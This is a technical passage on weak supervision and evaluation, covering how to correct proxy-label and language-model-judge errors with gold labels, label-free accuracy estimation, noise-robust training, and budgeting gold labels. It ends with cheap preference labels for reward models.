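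The estimate remains valid even if the classifier and the judge share errors. If developers trained the classifier on labels from the same language model that acts as the judge, the judge will mark many of the classifier's mistakes as correct, and its raw average will be far too high. Comparing the judge's labels with the gold labels reveals this overstatement and any other.

The method works only if the gold cases are a random sample of the same population as the judged cases, or a sample that researchers can reweight to match it. If the gold cases come from the proxy-selected data, such as people who declare a party, the correction removes the judge's error on those people but not on everyone else.

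The judge must also be independent of the gold cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that developing the judge on the same gold cases can make the estimate invalid, whereas a poor judge only makes it less precise. Researchers who try ten prompts and keep the one that best matches their 300 gold labels will probably measure too small an error. Projects that need their gold labels to train the judge can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which is to divide the gold cases into parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat for each part. This gives narrower margins of error than setting aside some of the gold labels for training.

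Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method called design-based supervised learning. It gives every case a corrected score:

corrected score = judge's score + (true value − judge's score)/π

The second term applies only to cases with gold labels, and π is the probability that a case gets one. Suppose the 300 gold cases in the example were a random 3% of the 10,000. A gold case that the judge wrongly approved then scores 1 − 1/0.03, or about −32, which cancels the judge's approval of about 32 similar cases without gold labels. In the gold sample, the judge's false approvals outnumber its false rejections by 27, so the correction subtracts 27/0.03 = 900 from the judge's 8,600 approvals. That leaves 7,700 of 10,000, or 77% again.

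Because π can differ between cases, researchers can gold-label a larger share of rare or doubtful cases, as long as they know π for every case and it is never zero. The full method also trains a model to improve the judge's scores before correcting them. The method needs all the cases at the start, so an estimate for this year's messages does not automatically hold for next year's.

### Language models as annotators

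Language models are cheap to run, so researchers may use their labels in place of gold labels. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression that treated every label as correct. Although the labels were 90% accurate, their errors biased the estimates, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

They also estimated how common various categories were in 17 real datasets, using labels from Flan-UL2, an open language model. The model correctly labelled 77.6% of the 500 texts in a misinformation dataset. With its labels alone, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Adding 100 gold labels and the correction removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 gold labels alone.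 On a toxic language dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction still removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for the gold labels alone.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on model labels and compared the conclusions. They call a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", whether or not it was intended.

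The best model, GPT-4o, produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed or reversed it 36% of the time. These two rates average 31%, while the smallest models averaged 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

In a task on 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt agreed well with human labels, with an F1 of 93%, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors can badly distort a comparison between groups if they fall mostly in one group.

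The 31% probably overstates how often a finding would change in substance. If the p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's labels, the result counts as a false positive, although the two values are nearly the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, reaching almost 70%, but they stayed high well away from it. The models are also at least a generation behind those of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the real task would be harder.

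They then tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels. With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of the comparisons without a real difference came out significant. Adding uncorrected model labels raised this to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, lowered it again, but their miss rate for real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections, since a method that produces significant results too easily will also detect more real differences.

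With 1,000 human labels, using them alone, without a correction, gave the best balance between false positives and misses at every significance threshold. This finding counts more heavily against the corrections, and it is hard to reconcile with the *PPI++* result that a tuned correction is essentially never worse than human labels alone. The corrections may need more gold labels than many of these comparisons had, but Baumann and colleagues did not establish the cause. Estimating one classifier's accuracy is simpler than comparing groups in a regression, and the arithmetic above applies to it directly. Even so, a project that reports a corrected estimate should also report the gold-only estimate. The two should usually be close, and a large difference would suggest a mistake in the sampling or the judging.

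Using several language models as judges adds less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent information as this many judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

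The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, about one point above their average accuracy.

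Faulty reference labels could explain some of that correlation, because three correct judges all count as wrong on a mislabelled pair. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among the ten small judges barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would have little effect. For judges that appear wrong on only 8%, bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong, so the pattern is not unique to one set of judges. A unanimous panel therefore cannot replace gold labels, although a panel corrected with gold labels may work better than a single judge corrected the same way.

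### When there are no gold labels

Without gold labels, researchers have the proxy-labelled test set, an unlabelled generic sample and the classifier's outputs on both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that these cannot determine accuracy on the generic data without an assumption about how the generic data differ from the test data. This would be true even if every label in the test set were correct.

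For example, suppose a classifier marks a message as a complaint if it contains the word "refund". In the labelled data, half of the messages are complaints. The word appears in 60% of the complaints and 10% of the other messages, so the classifier is 75% accurate on this data. The word appears in 20% of messages in the generic sample, compared with 35% in the labelled data.

The word "refund" may be rarer but still indicate a complaint as reliably as in the labelled data, where 86% of the messages with the word are complaints and 69% of those without it are not. This is covariate shift, and the classifier's accuracy is 73%. Alternatively, complaints may be rarer but people write them in the same way. This is label shift, in which case complaints make up 20% of the messages and the accuracy is 84%. The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, so no method that relies on them can determine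 which figure is right. If "refund" has also changed its meaning, both figures are wrong.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that return a set of possible answers. Unlabelled inputs can show that the data have changed, but if the change could be of any kind, checking whether the classifier's guarantees still hold requires labels from the new setting.

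Every label-free method depends on an assumption. Importance weighting recomputes accuracy after giving more weight to labelled test cases that resemble common generic ones. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the inputs have changed, as do most methods of this kind according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). In distant supervision, weighting also can't account for kinds of people the proxy never selects, because there are no labelled cases of them to weight.

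**Confidence thresholds.** Most classifiers give each answer a probability, and the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities. This estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg and colleagues instead set a confidence threshold using labelled test cases. If the classifier is right on 88% of those cases, they choose the threshold that 88% of them exceed. The estimated accuracy on generic data is the share of generic cases above that threshold.

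This worked well for many kinds of change. On newly collected photographs for ImageNet, the estimate was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6 points for average confidence. On Amazon reviews, it was off by 1.6 points. The average error was larger, between 7 and 18 points depending on the dataset, when the test classes contained kinds of objects that were absent from training, such as new breeds of dog. Distant supervision creates a similar situation when the generic data include kinds of people whom the proxy never selected.

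Errors in the proxy labels also affect the threshold. If a classifier scores 92% against the proxy labels but its true accuracy on the same cases is 88%, researchers without gold labels will set the threshold to match 92%. The estimate will then be 4 points too high, even on new data that is just like the test data.

Recent work has improved confidence-based estimates, but mostly for other kinds of change. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that classifiers trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They adjust the confidence separately for each class and combine several confidence measures. In tests across 6,572 settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The method also estimates recall, precision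 and F1. But they focused on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different hospital's scanner, and adjusted the confidence on correctly labelled data.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method that uses the class shares in the training data as a reference. The second method was less sensitive to changes in the mix of the detector's predictions, and most of its errors were below 10 points. In distant supervision, however, the training data often have the wrong class shares. A 10-point error would also be almost half the 21-point gap in the earlier worked example.

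**Distance between datasets.** Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predict accuracy from how much the new data differ from the training data. They made thousands of artificial test sets by changing the backgrounds, colours and angles of labelled images. For each set, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the distance between the set's features and those of the training images. Accuracy fell steadily as distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91, so they trained models to predict accuracy from distance.

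Their best model predicted that a digit classifier would be 27.5% accurate on photographs of house numbers, and the true figure was 25.5%. But for Caltech, a collection of photographs with plain backgrounds, a simple straight-line prediction gave 80% when the true accuracy was 93%. The plain backgrounds increased the distance from the training images, but they also made the objects easier to recognise. A neural network that used more detailed statistics predicted 89%.

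This result is promising, but five real test sets are too few for a reliable test. The method also assumes that artificial changes can imitate the real ones. Researchers can rotate a photograph, but it is much harder to make the tweets of self-declared partisans resemble those of people who never mention a party. Deng and Zheng also warn that if the new images belonged to entirely different classes, their model would still return an estimate, and it would clearly be wrong.

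**Agreement between models.** When two classifiers give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, so disagreement on unlabelled data is a sign of errors. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate accuracy from agreement. The researchers measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar data and on new data. On many datasets, the two rates fell along a straight line once rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%, and the networks' accuracies fell along almost the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on new data from accuracy on familiar data.

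On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected images for a standard benchmark, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy for a network that is 95% accurate on the original images, while the line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9%. On datasets where the pattern held, the method's average error was 2 points or less.

The pattern did not hold in every case. On tissue images from a new hospital, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. A poor fit for agreement is a useful warning, because accuracy also followed no clear line in those cases. A good fit is less reassuring in distant supervision, because networks that all learned the same publisher's house style from the same proxy labels could agree on an article and all be wrong. The conversion also starts from accuracy on familiar data, which in practice would be the proxy test score.

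Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found an example of this problem in language models. They asked models from two leading families many variants of financial questions and compared consistency with accuracy. On some questions, a model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A measure based on agreement alone cannot detect such errors, because answers that never vary look the most reliable even when they are wrong.

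A very small gold sample can be as accurate as these label-free estimates. For a classifier that is 77% accurate, an estimate from ten random gold labels is off by about 11 points on average, and one from 100 is off by about 3.4 points. By this measure, the confidence threshold, which was off by 7 to 18 points on unfamiliar kinds of objects, did no better than 3 to 26 gold labels would. Label-free estimates are more useful for deciding where to collect gold labels, since a sudden drop in confidence or agreement on one platform is a good reason to start there.

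## Training to narrow the gap

Better training can recover only part of an accuracy gap, such as 7 of the 21 points in the earlier worked example. A change in training can also shrink the gap by lowering the proxy test score while generic accuracy stays the same, so generic accuracy is a better measure of improvement than the size of the gap.

### Triggers and negative examples

The easiest changes come before training starts. One is to delete the trigger from the input. Another, just as important, is to choose the negative examples carefully. If all the positives concern one topic and the negatives cover many, the classifier can separate them by topic alone. Ernala and colleagues' follower classifier did this when it learned to detect talk of mental health.

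The remedy is to take negative examples from the same topic as the positive ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model first picked out the 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of 277,902. People and other language models then sorted these into hostile and not hostile. Comments that criticised immigration policy without attacking immigrants became negative examples, so a classifier could no longer rely on a word like "refugee" to tell the two classes apart.

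Matching by topic leaves off-topic comments, which made up 91% of the collection, out of the training set. Developers must either run the same topic filter when they use the classifier or add some off-topic negatives to the training set. Matching will probably also lower the proxy test score, since the test no longer contains the easy negatives. Matching reduces the part of the gap that comes from shortcuts, but it doesn't help with positive cases that the proxy never selects.

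### Combining labelling functions

Combining several labelling functions can correct individual functions' mistakes and may cover cases that any single one would miss. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which counts every function equally. But *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018) points out that functions vary widely in accuracy and coverage.

Suppose three functions label every email as spam or not spam. They are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the emails are spam. The majority is right 83% of the time, which is worse than using the first function alone. A label model instead weights each vote by the function's accuracy, a:

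weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

The weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The first function outweighs the other two combined, and the weighted vote is 90% accurate. If the first function votes "spam" and the other two vote "not spam", the probability of spam is 72%, and the classifier can train on that probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

The label model can estimate the accuracies without any gold labels. *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) describes a simple version, in which each function has one probability of voting and another of being right, the two classes are equally common, and the functions vote independently once the true class is fixed. If A₁₂ is how often functions 1 and 2 agree, then:

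2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

With three functions there are three such equations and three unknowns, so:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

In the example, the agreement rates are 66%, 58% and 54%. The right-hand side is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, which gives a₁ = 90%, the correct answer.

The method gives badly wrong estimates if the functions are not independent. If the third function is replaced with a copy of the second, those two always agree, and the same equations give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 66% for the best function. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) calls independence a common assumption and offers a way to detect dependencies from the votes, which users previously had to specify themselves. Asking one language model the same question five times does not produce five independent functions either,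 and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats such repeated ratings as correlated.

It helps to base the labeling functions on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS*, which looks for wrong answers in database-query benchmarks, combines the results of running a query with checks of its structure and its match to the question. Votes from different categories had an average correlation of 0.081. This makes it unlikely that the functions duplicate one another, but it suggests that many of them are weak. Two functions with independent errors, each 90% accurate on equally common classes, would have a correlation of 0.64 because both would usually be right.

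In practice, the label model's weights often matter little. They can help only where a weighted vote would overturn a wrong majority. *Snorkel* (2017) estimates how often that could happen and uses the estimate to decide whether to skip the label model. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared majority vote with three label models on three tasks, each with five amounts of gold data for further training. Majority vote was within 2 points of the best method in all 15 comparisons. FlyingSquid, which estimates accuracies from groups of three functions, was usually the worst.

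### Correcting the loss for label noise

If developers know how often the proxy mislabels each class, they can allow for it during training. The error rates go into a noise matrix, T, where T_ij is the probability that a case whose true class is i gets the proxy label j. For example:

| True class | Positive proxy label | Negative proxy label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 20% |
| Negative | 5% | 95% |

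*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to use the matrix to change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the label in the data.

The forward correction converts the classifier's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the proxy label:

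p(proxy label j) = Σᵢ p(true class i) × T_ij

Suppose the classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being positive. The chance of a positive proxy label is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%. If the proxy label is negative, the loss is −ln 0.275, or 1.29. Without the correction, it would be −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The correction lowers the loss here because the proxy labels 20% of positive messages as negative.

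The backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. In the same example, the loss becomes −0.48 for a positive proxy label and 2.45 for a negative one. For a message that really is positive, the average is 0.8 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × 2.45 = 0.105, the loss that a correct label would have given. The correction is therefore right on average, but it can be unstable when the labels are very noisy. At the error rates that Roller and Stevenson found for "may treat", some corrected losses would be about 3 times the loss for one label minus about 2 times the loss for the other. The forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

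With enough data, this kind of noise mainly puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the example, the chance of a positive proxy label is 5% + 75% × p, where p is the true probability that a case is positive. A classifier that learned these chances perfectly would still rank cases in the right order, but it would mark a case positive only when p exceeded 60%. Developers with enough gold labels to reset the threshold could get much of the benefit without changing the loss.

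Neither correction helps much with errors that depend on the content of a case. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, matched Estonian text against lists of people, places and organisations to label it. Tartu, for example, is both a city and a personal name. A noise matrix can record how often places get the label "person", but not that names like Tartu cause the errors.

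The matrix also has to come from somewhere. Patrini and colleagues estimate it without gold labels by finding, for each class, a case that almost certainly belongs to it and reading off the predicted proxy labels. In distant supervision, however, the most confident case may just be the one with the clearest trigger. Hedderich and colleagues instead ran the labelling script on gold-labelled cases and counted the errors:

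T_ij ≈ (gold cases of class i with proxy label j) / (gold cases of class i)

The expected squared error of each estimated matrix entry T_ij is T_ij(1 − T_ij)/n_i, where n_i is the number of gold cases in class i. Collecting a fixed number of gold cases per class is therefore better than sampling at random. Only about 8,000 of the 217,000 words in the Estonian data belonged to names of people, so a random 200 words would include about seven. Random sampling roughly tripled the matrix's error on this dataset. Correcting for noise usually improved the classifier, but made it worse in a few cases with very little gold data.

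### Adjusting for class share

Even a classifier that has learned the right patterns can predict a class too often if that class was more common in training than in the test data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Looking Beyond Label Noise*, found this problem in two distantly supervised collections for relation extraction. In one, KBP, 74% of the training examples had no relation, compared with 86% of the human-labelled test examples. A neural network trained on KBP predicted "no relation" for 76% of the test examples, close to the training share.

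To isolate the effect, Ye and colleagues took a human-labelled dataset, TACRED, and drew five training sets of about 10,000 examples with increasingly distorted class shares. All three systems they tested scored steadily lower as the distortion grew. Wrong proxy labels cannot explain the drop, because people had labelled all the examples.

Their adjustment multiplies the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its two shares, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

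adjusted p(class) ∝ p(class) × (share in use / share in training)

In a neural network, this amounts to adding the logarithm of the ratio to the class's bias term, a constant in the final layer. Suppose a KBP classifier gives a 55% chance that a sentence states some relation. The ratio is 14.3/25.7 for "relation" and 85.7/74.3 for "no relation". The adjustment lowers the chance of a relation to 37%, so the answer changes to "no relation".

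The adjustment raised the F1 of the neural networks by an average of 3.7 points on KBP and 2.1 points on the New York Times collection. The largest gain was from 31.6 to 38.8. The adjustment gave no consistent gain on the original TACRED, where the class shares already matched. These results support the explanation, although the KBP and New York Times test sets had only 289 and 395 sentences. Ye and colleagues also used 20% of each test set to estimate the shares, so the method needs some gold labels from the data the classifier will label.

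A simpler method worked about as well. The researchers had the system answer "no relation" whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which they tuned on the same 20%. For one network on KBP, this raised F1 from 37.8 to 45.0, compared with 42.3 for the better version of the class-share adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that examples of each class look the same in training and in use. If ordinary Republicans write differently from self-declared ones, changing the expected number of Republicans will not help the classifier recognise them.

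### Weighting the cases

Developers can use importance weighting in training as well as in testing. The weight of each case is:

weight(x) = p_generic(x) / p_selected(x)

Importance weighting changes how much each training case counts in the loss. If a kind of case is four times as common in generic data as in the proxy-selected data, each such case counts four times. Estimating the weights requires unlabelled generic cases but no gold labels. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that the method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases differs between the two datasets but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Weighting therefore does not correct wrong proxy labels or a proxy whose meaning changes.

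Suppose 80% of generic Twitter users seldom mention politics, and a proxy selects 1,000 users for training. The usefulness of the weighted data depends on how many quiet users are among them. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

| Quiet users among the 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
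| 200 | 4 | 308 |
| 10 | 80 | 16 |
| 0 | Undefined | None |

In the second row, ten people carry 80% of the weight, and one wrong label among them could change the classifier noticeably. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single example can dominate training in this way. In the last row, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero. Software would still produce weights for the other users, but no weighting of talkative users can show how quiet ones write. Distant supervision often violates the formal condition given in *Stratified Learning* (2021), that every kind of case in the generic data must also occur in the training data.

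Recent refinements address unstable weights but not missing cases. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the first row rises from 308 to 640, but quiet users carry half of the total weight instead of 80%. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to summarise each case, then computes weights from the summaries. This had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six datasets. The network learns to summarise from the training labels, so in distant supervision the summaries could leave out the features that distinguish quiet users.

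Adding more data of the same kind may not narrow the gap. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors of machine-written text still did badly on new topics when trained on several pooled collections. At a usable threshold, a detector with a good AUC labelled most human-written text from unfamiliar sources as machine-written. Corrections for distribution shift have also failed on safety classifiers. When the proxy selects nobody from an important group, the only real remedy is to get labels for that group from another source.

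### How many gold labels replace the proxy

All of these methods have settings, such as when to stop training, that developers usually choose by checking performance on validation data. If those data have gold labels, developers could have trained on the labels instead. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weaker Than You Think* whether training on the labels would have been a better use of them.

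Researchers tested five ways of training on proxy labels with eight English datasets, covering topics, sentiment, question types, relations and names. Every method did better than the proxy labels when gold validation data was used. With proxy-labelled validation data, the methods barely beat the proxy labels, and choosing the settings at random worked just as well. Scores against proxy labels did not help determine when the classifier had begun to learn the proxy's mistakes.

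The next experiment trained classifiers only on the gold validation cases, without the proxy labels. For most of the datasets that required classifying whole texts or relations, 10 to 20 gold cases per class were enough to match or beat COSINE, one of the strongest methods in the comparison. For the two datasets that required finding names, reaching that level took 50 gold sentences on one and 400 on the other.

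Training on the proxy labels first and then on the gold ones was the best simple way to use both. It matched or beat the complicated methods, even when those were also followed by a second round of training on gold labels. But with 50 gold cases per class, or 500 gold-labeled sentences for finding names, starting from proxy labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Gold cases that contradicted the proxy were especially useful in the second round. For a fixed number of gold cases, performance was best when about half agreed with the proxy, and it fell considerably when more than 70% did. This makes sense because a gold label that confirms the proxy label cannot correct a mistake the classifier learned from the proxy.

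Zhang and colleagues replied that these datasets were too easy. They repeated the comparison on six of them and confirmed that fewer than 200 gold labels were enough on four. Then they tried harder tasks. With 77 types of banking query or 31 categories of Amazon product, training on gold labels alone needed more than 1,000 to catch up with methods that also used proxy labels. In a third task, a law student wrote the labelling functions for finding unfair terms in online contracts. With all 200 available gold labels, F1 was 0.58 with proxy labels and 0.35 without them, according to the table of results. (The text describes a lead of only 5%.)

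The quality of the functions also mattered. After Zhang and colleagues improved the functions for ChemProt, a collection of sentences about chemicals and proteins, with advice from a neuroscience student, the precision of the proxy labels rose from 55% to 63%, and the number of gold labels needed to match them rose from 800 to about 1,600.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Spread over 77 classes, 1,000 gold labels is only 13 per class, which is close to Zhu and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20. Their figure also comes from a comparison with a method that used gold labels only for validation. Zhang and colleagues compared against a method that could train on gold labels after the proxy labels, which is harder to beat.

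The catch-up point can also make a small benefit look large. On ChemProt with the improved functions, proxy labels raised accuracy from 50% to 63% when there were 100 gold labels, but by only half a percentage point when there were 803. The count also leaves out some of the gold labels used to create the proxy labels, since the researchers looked at 250 gold-labelled examples while writing the functions for the Amazon task.

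Proxy labels are most useful when there are many classes, when experts can write good rules, and when gold labels are very scarce. For a task with two classes and ordinary language, a developer should try a few dozen gold labels first.

Neither study shows what happens when the topic or population changes, because both drew their test data from the same collections as their training data. A few gold cases from a new population might help even more, since they would include people the proxy never selects. But a classifier trained on 20 cases might miss most of the variety in that population, and a large proxy-labelled set could help with that. An experiment to test this would need to vary the source of the gold labels as well as their number.

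Evaluation has been a similar problem in the related field of partial-label learning, where each example comes with several possible labels, one of which is correct. Wang and colleagues report that researchers in this field lacked sound ways to choose settings and so systematically underestimated older and simpler methods.

### Labels written by language models

A language model can label any text, so developers can draw a random sample of general data and have the model label all of it. This would remove the selection problem, but the labels would still contain errors. The recent studies mostly measure those errors, because their training and test data come from the same restricted sources.

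*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* compared 1,497 human labels with 11,451 labels from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Four small classifiers trained on the model's labels reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.93, about 98% of their scores with human labels. When the two training sets were the same size, classifiers trained on human labels scored about 3 points higher. Using all 11,451 model labels narrowed the gap to between 1 and 2.3 points.

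Three of the four classifiers did worse when trained on a mix of human and model labels than on human labels alone. Human labels made up only 12% of the mix, so the model's mistakes may have outweighed them. Training on the model's labels first and the human labels second might have avoided this, but the researchers did not try it. Their test set was also fairly easy, because it came from the same 112 security accounts as the training data and left out tweets on which the annotators disagreed.

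Hakimi and colleagues found that with 3,800 training comments, labels from GPT-5.2 worked about as well as labels from crowd workers. With 24,774 comments, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results on three of four classifiers. GPT-5.2's labels for the whole collection cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels.

The human training labels in that comparison were noisy, however. Each comment had only one annotator, and agreement between annotators was only moderate, while the test labels came from a majority of at least three people. The result shows that a language model can replace a single crowd worker on this task, but it doesn't show that a model can replace careful gold labelling.

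The wording of the question made a large difference. Annotators and models first judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. With these two questions, GPT-5.2 marked 22% of comments as hostile, the same share as in the gold labels. With a single overall question, it marked 30%, and the advantage over human labels disappeared.

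*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tested whether agreement between models makes their labels safer to train on. It trained the same systems to match text to accounting regulations, using either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs that three language models had all accepted. The human labels gave better results on regulations seen in training, and the model labels gave better results on new ones, where recall was 40% against 36% in one comparison and 48% against 32% in the other. The paper presents this as support for model labels. But there were only 25 new regulations, so the leads amount to about one regulation and four, and all the confidence intervals overlap.

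The main danger is that a language model's errors follow a pattern, which a classifier can learn. In a test of only 280 tweets, all about abortion, *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three models labelled too many as neutral with each of four prompts. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the category "Other" 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as people did. Claude used "Other" only 0.6 times as often as people did, but used "National" twice as often. A classifier trained on any of these models' labels would learn from the wrong class proportions.

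Combining models does not necessarily solve this, because their errors can be correlated, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found. Adding more of the same labels does not necessarily solve it either. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) uses experiments on four datasets to dispute the idea that more data always helps. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but developers still need gold labels to find the ones that remain.

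### Spending a fixed budget of gold labels

Suppose a project can afford 1,000 gold labels for a two-class task in which neither class is rare. A reasonable plan would be:

1. **Reserve the test set.** Draw 400 generic cases at random, label them, and do not use them for anything until the end.
2. **Label another 200 random generic cases for validation.** Use them to estimate the class shares, set the threshold and decide when to stop training. Run the proxy on them as well, to see which cases it misses and which it gets wrong.
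3. **Spend the other 400 on training.** Start with kinds of cases that the proxy never selects. Then look for likely contradictions, such as cases on which the labelling functions disagree. Keep the gold labels that confirm the proxy, since Zhu and colleagues' result is a reason to look for contradictions, not to throw other labels away.
4. **Train at least three classifiers.** Use gold labels alone for the first, proxy labels alone for the second, and proxy labels followed by gold labels for the third. Compare them on the validation cases, and choose the simplest if the scores are close.
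5. **Test the chosen classifier once** on the 400 reserved cases.

There is little reason to use active learning, in which the classifier selects the next cases to label. Hakimi and colleagues tested four versions, and none was reliably better than random sampling, at least in a collection they had already filtered by topic.

If one class is rare, the test set needs weighted sampling by score. Tasks with many classes need a larger share of the gold labels for training, because ten labels for each of 77 classes is 770 labels. With two classes and only 100 gold labels, a project could train on 20, use fixed settings instead of a validation set, and test on the other 80. The margin of error would be about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

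## Preference labels from cheap proxies

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Training a chatbot can take hundreds of thousands of these labels, and careful ones are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with a language model. Forum votes and clicks on a thumbs-up button cost even less. As with emoticons and Twitter profiles, these cheap labels may be wrong, and the pairs that get them may be unusual.

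### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is a program that gives each answer a score, r, which should be higher for better answers. The usual way to train one relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 means a predicted 82% chance that A is the better answer. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores together about 4.5 times as hard. Across many similar pairs, the two effects balance when 82% of the labels favour A. A few more wrong labels would shrink the difference, but A would still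 score higher as long as more than half of the labels favoured it.

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

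### Votes, clicks, AI verdicts and model size

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) takes its labels from votes on Reddit. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, but early comments get more votes because more people see them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. (One line of its documentation gives the order the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

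This rule removes a likely source of errors, but it also removes every pair in which the earlier comment won, even if that comment was much better. A later comment that still outscores an earlier one is probably much better, so the remaining pairs should be easier than average. Preferences are also easier to predict when one comment scored far higher than the other, so the dataset's creators recommend reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios. They also warn that the winning comment is not always the more factual one, and that voters can see the current score and tend to follow it.

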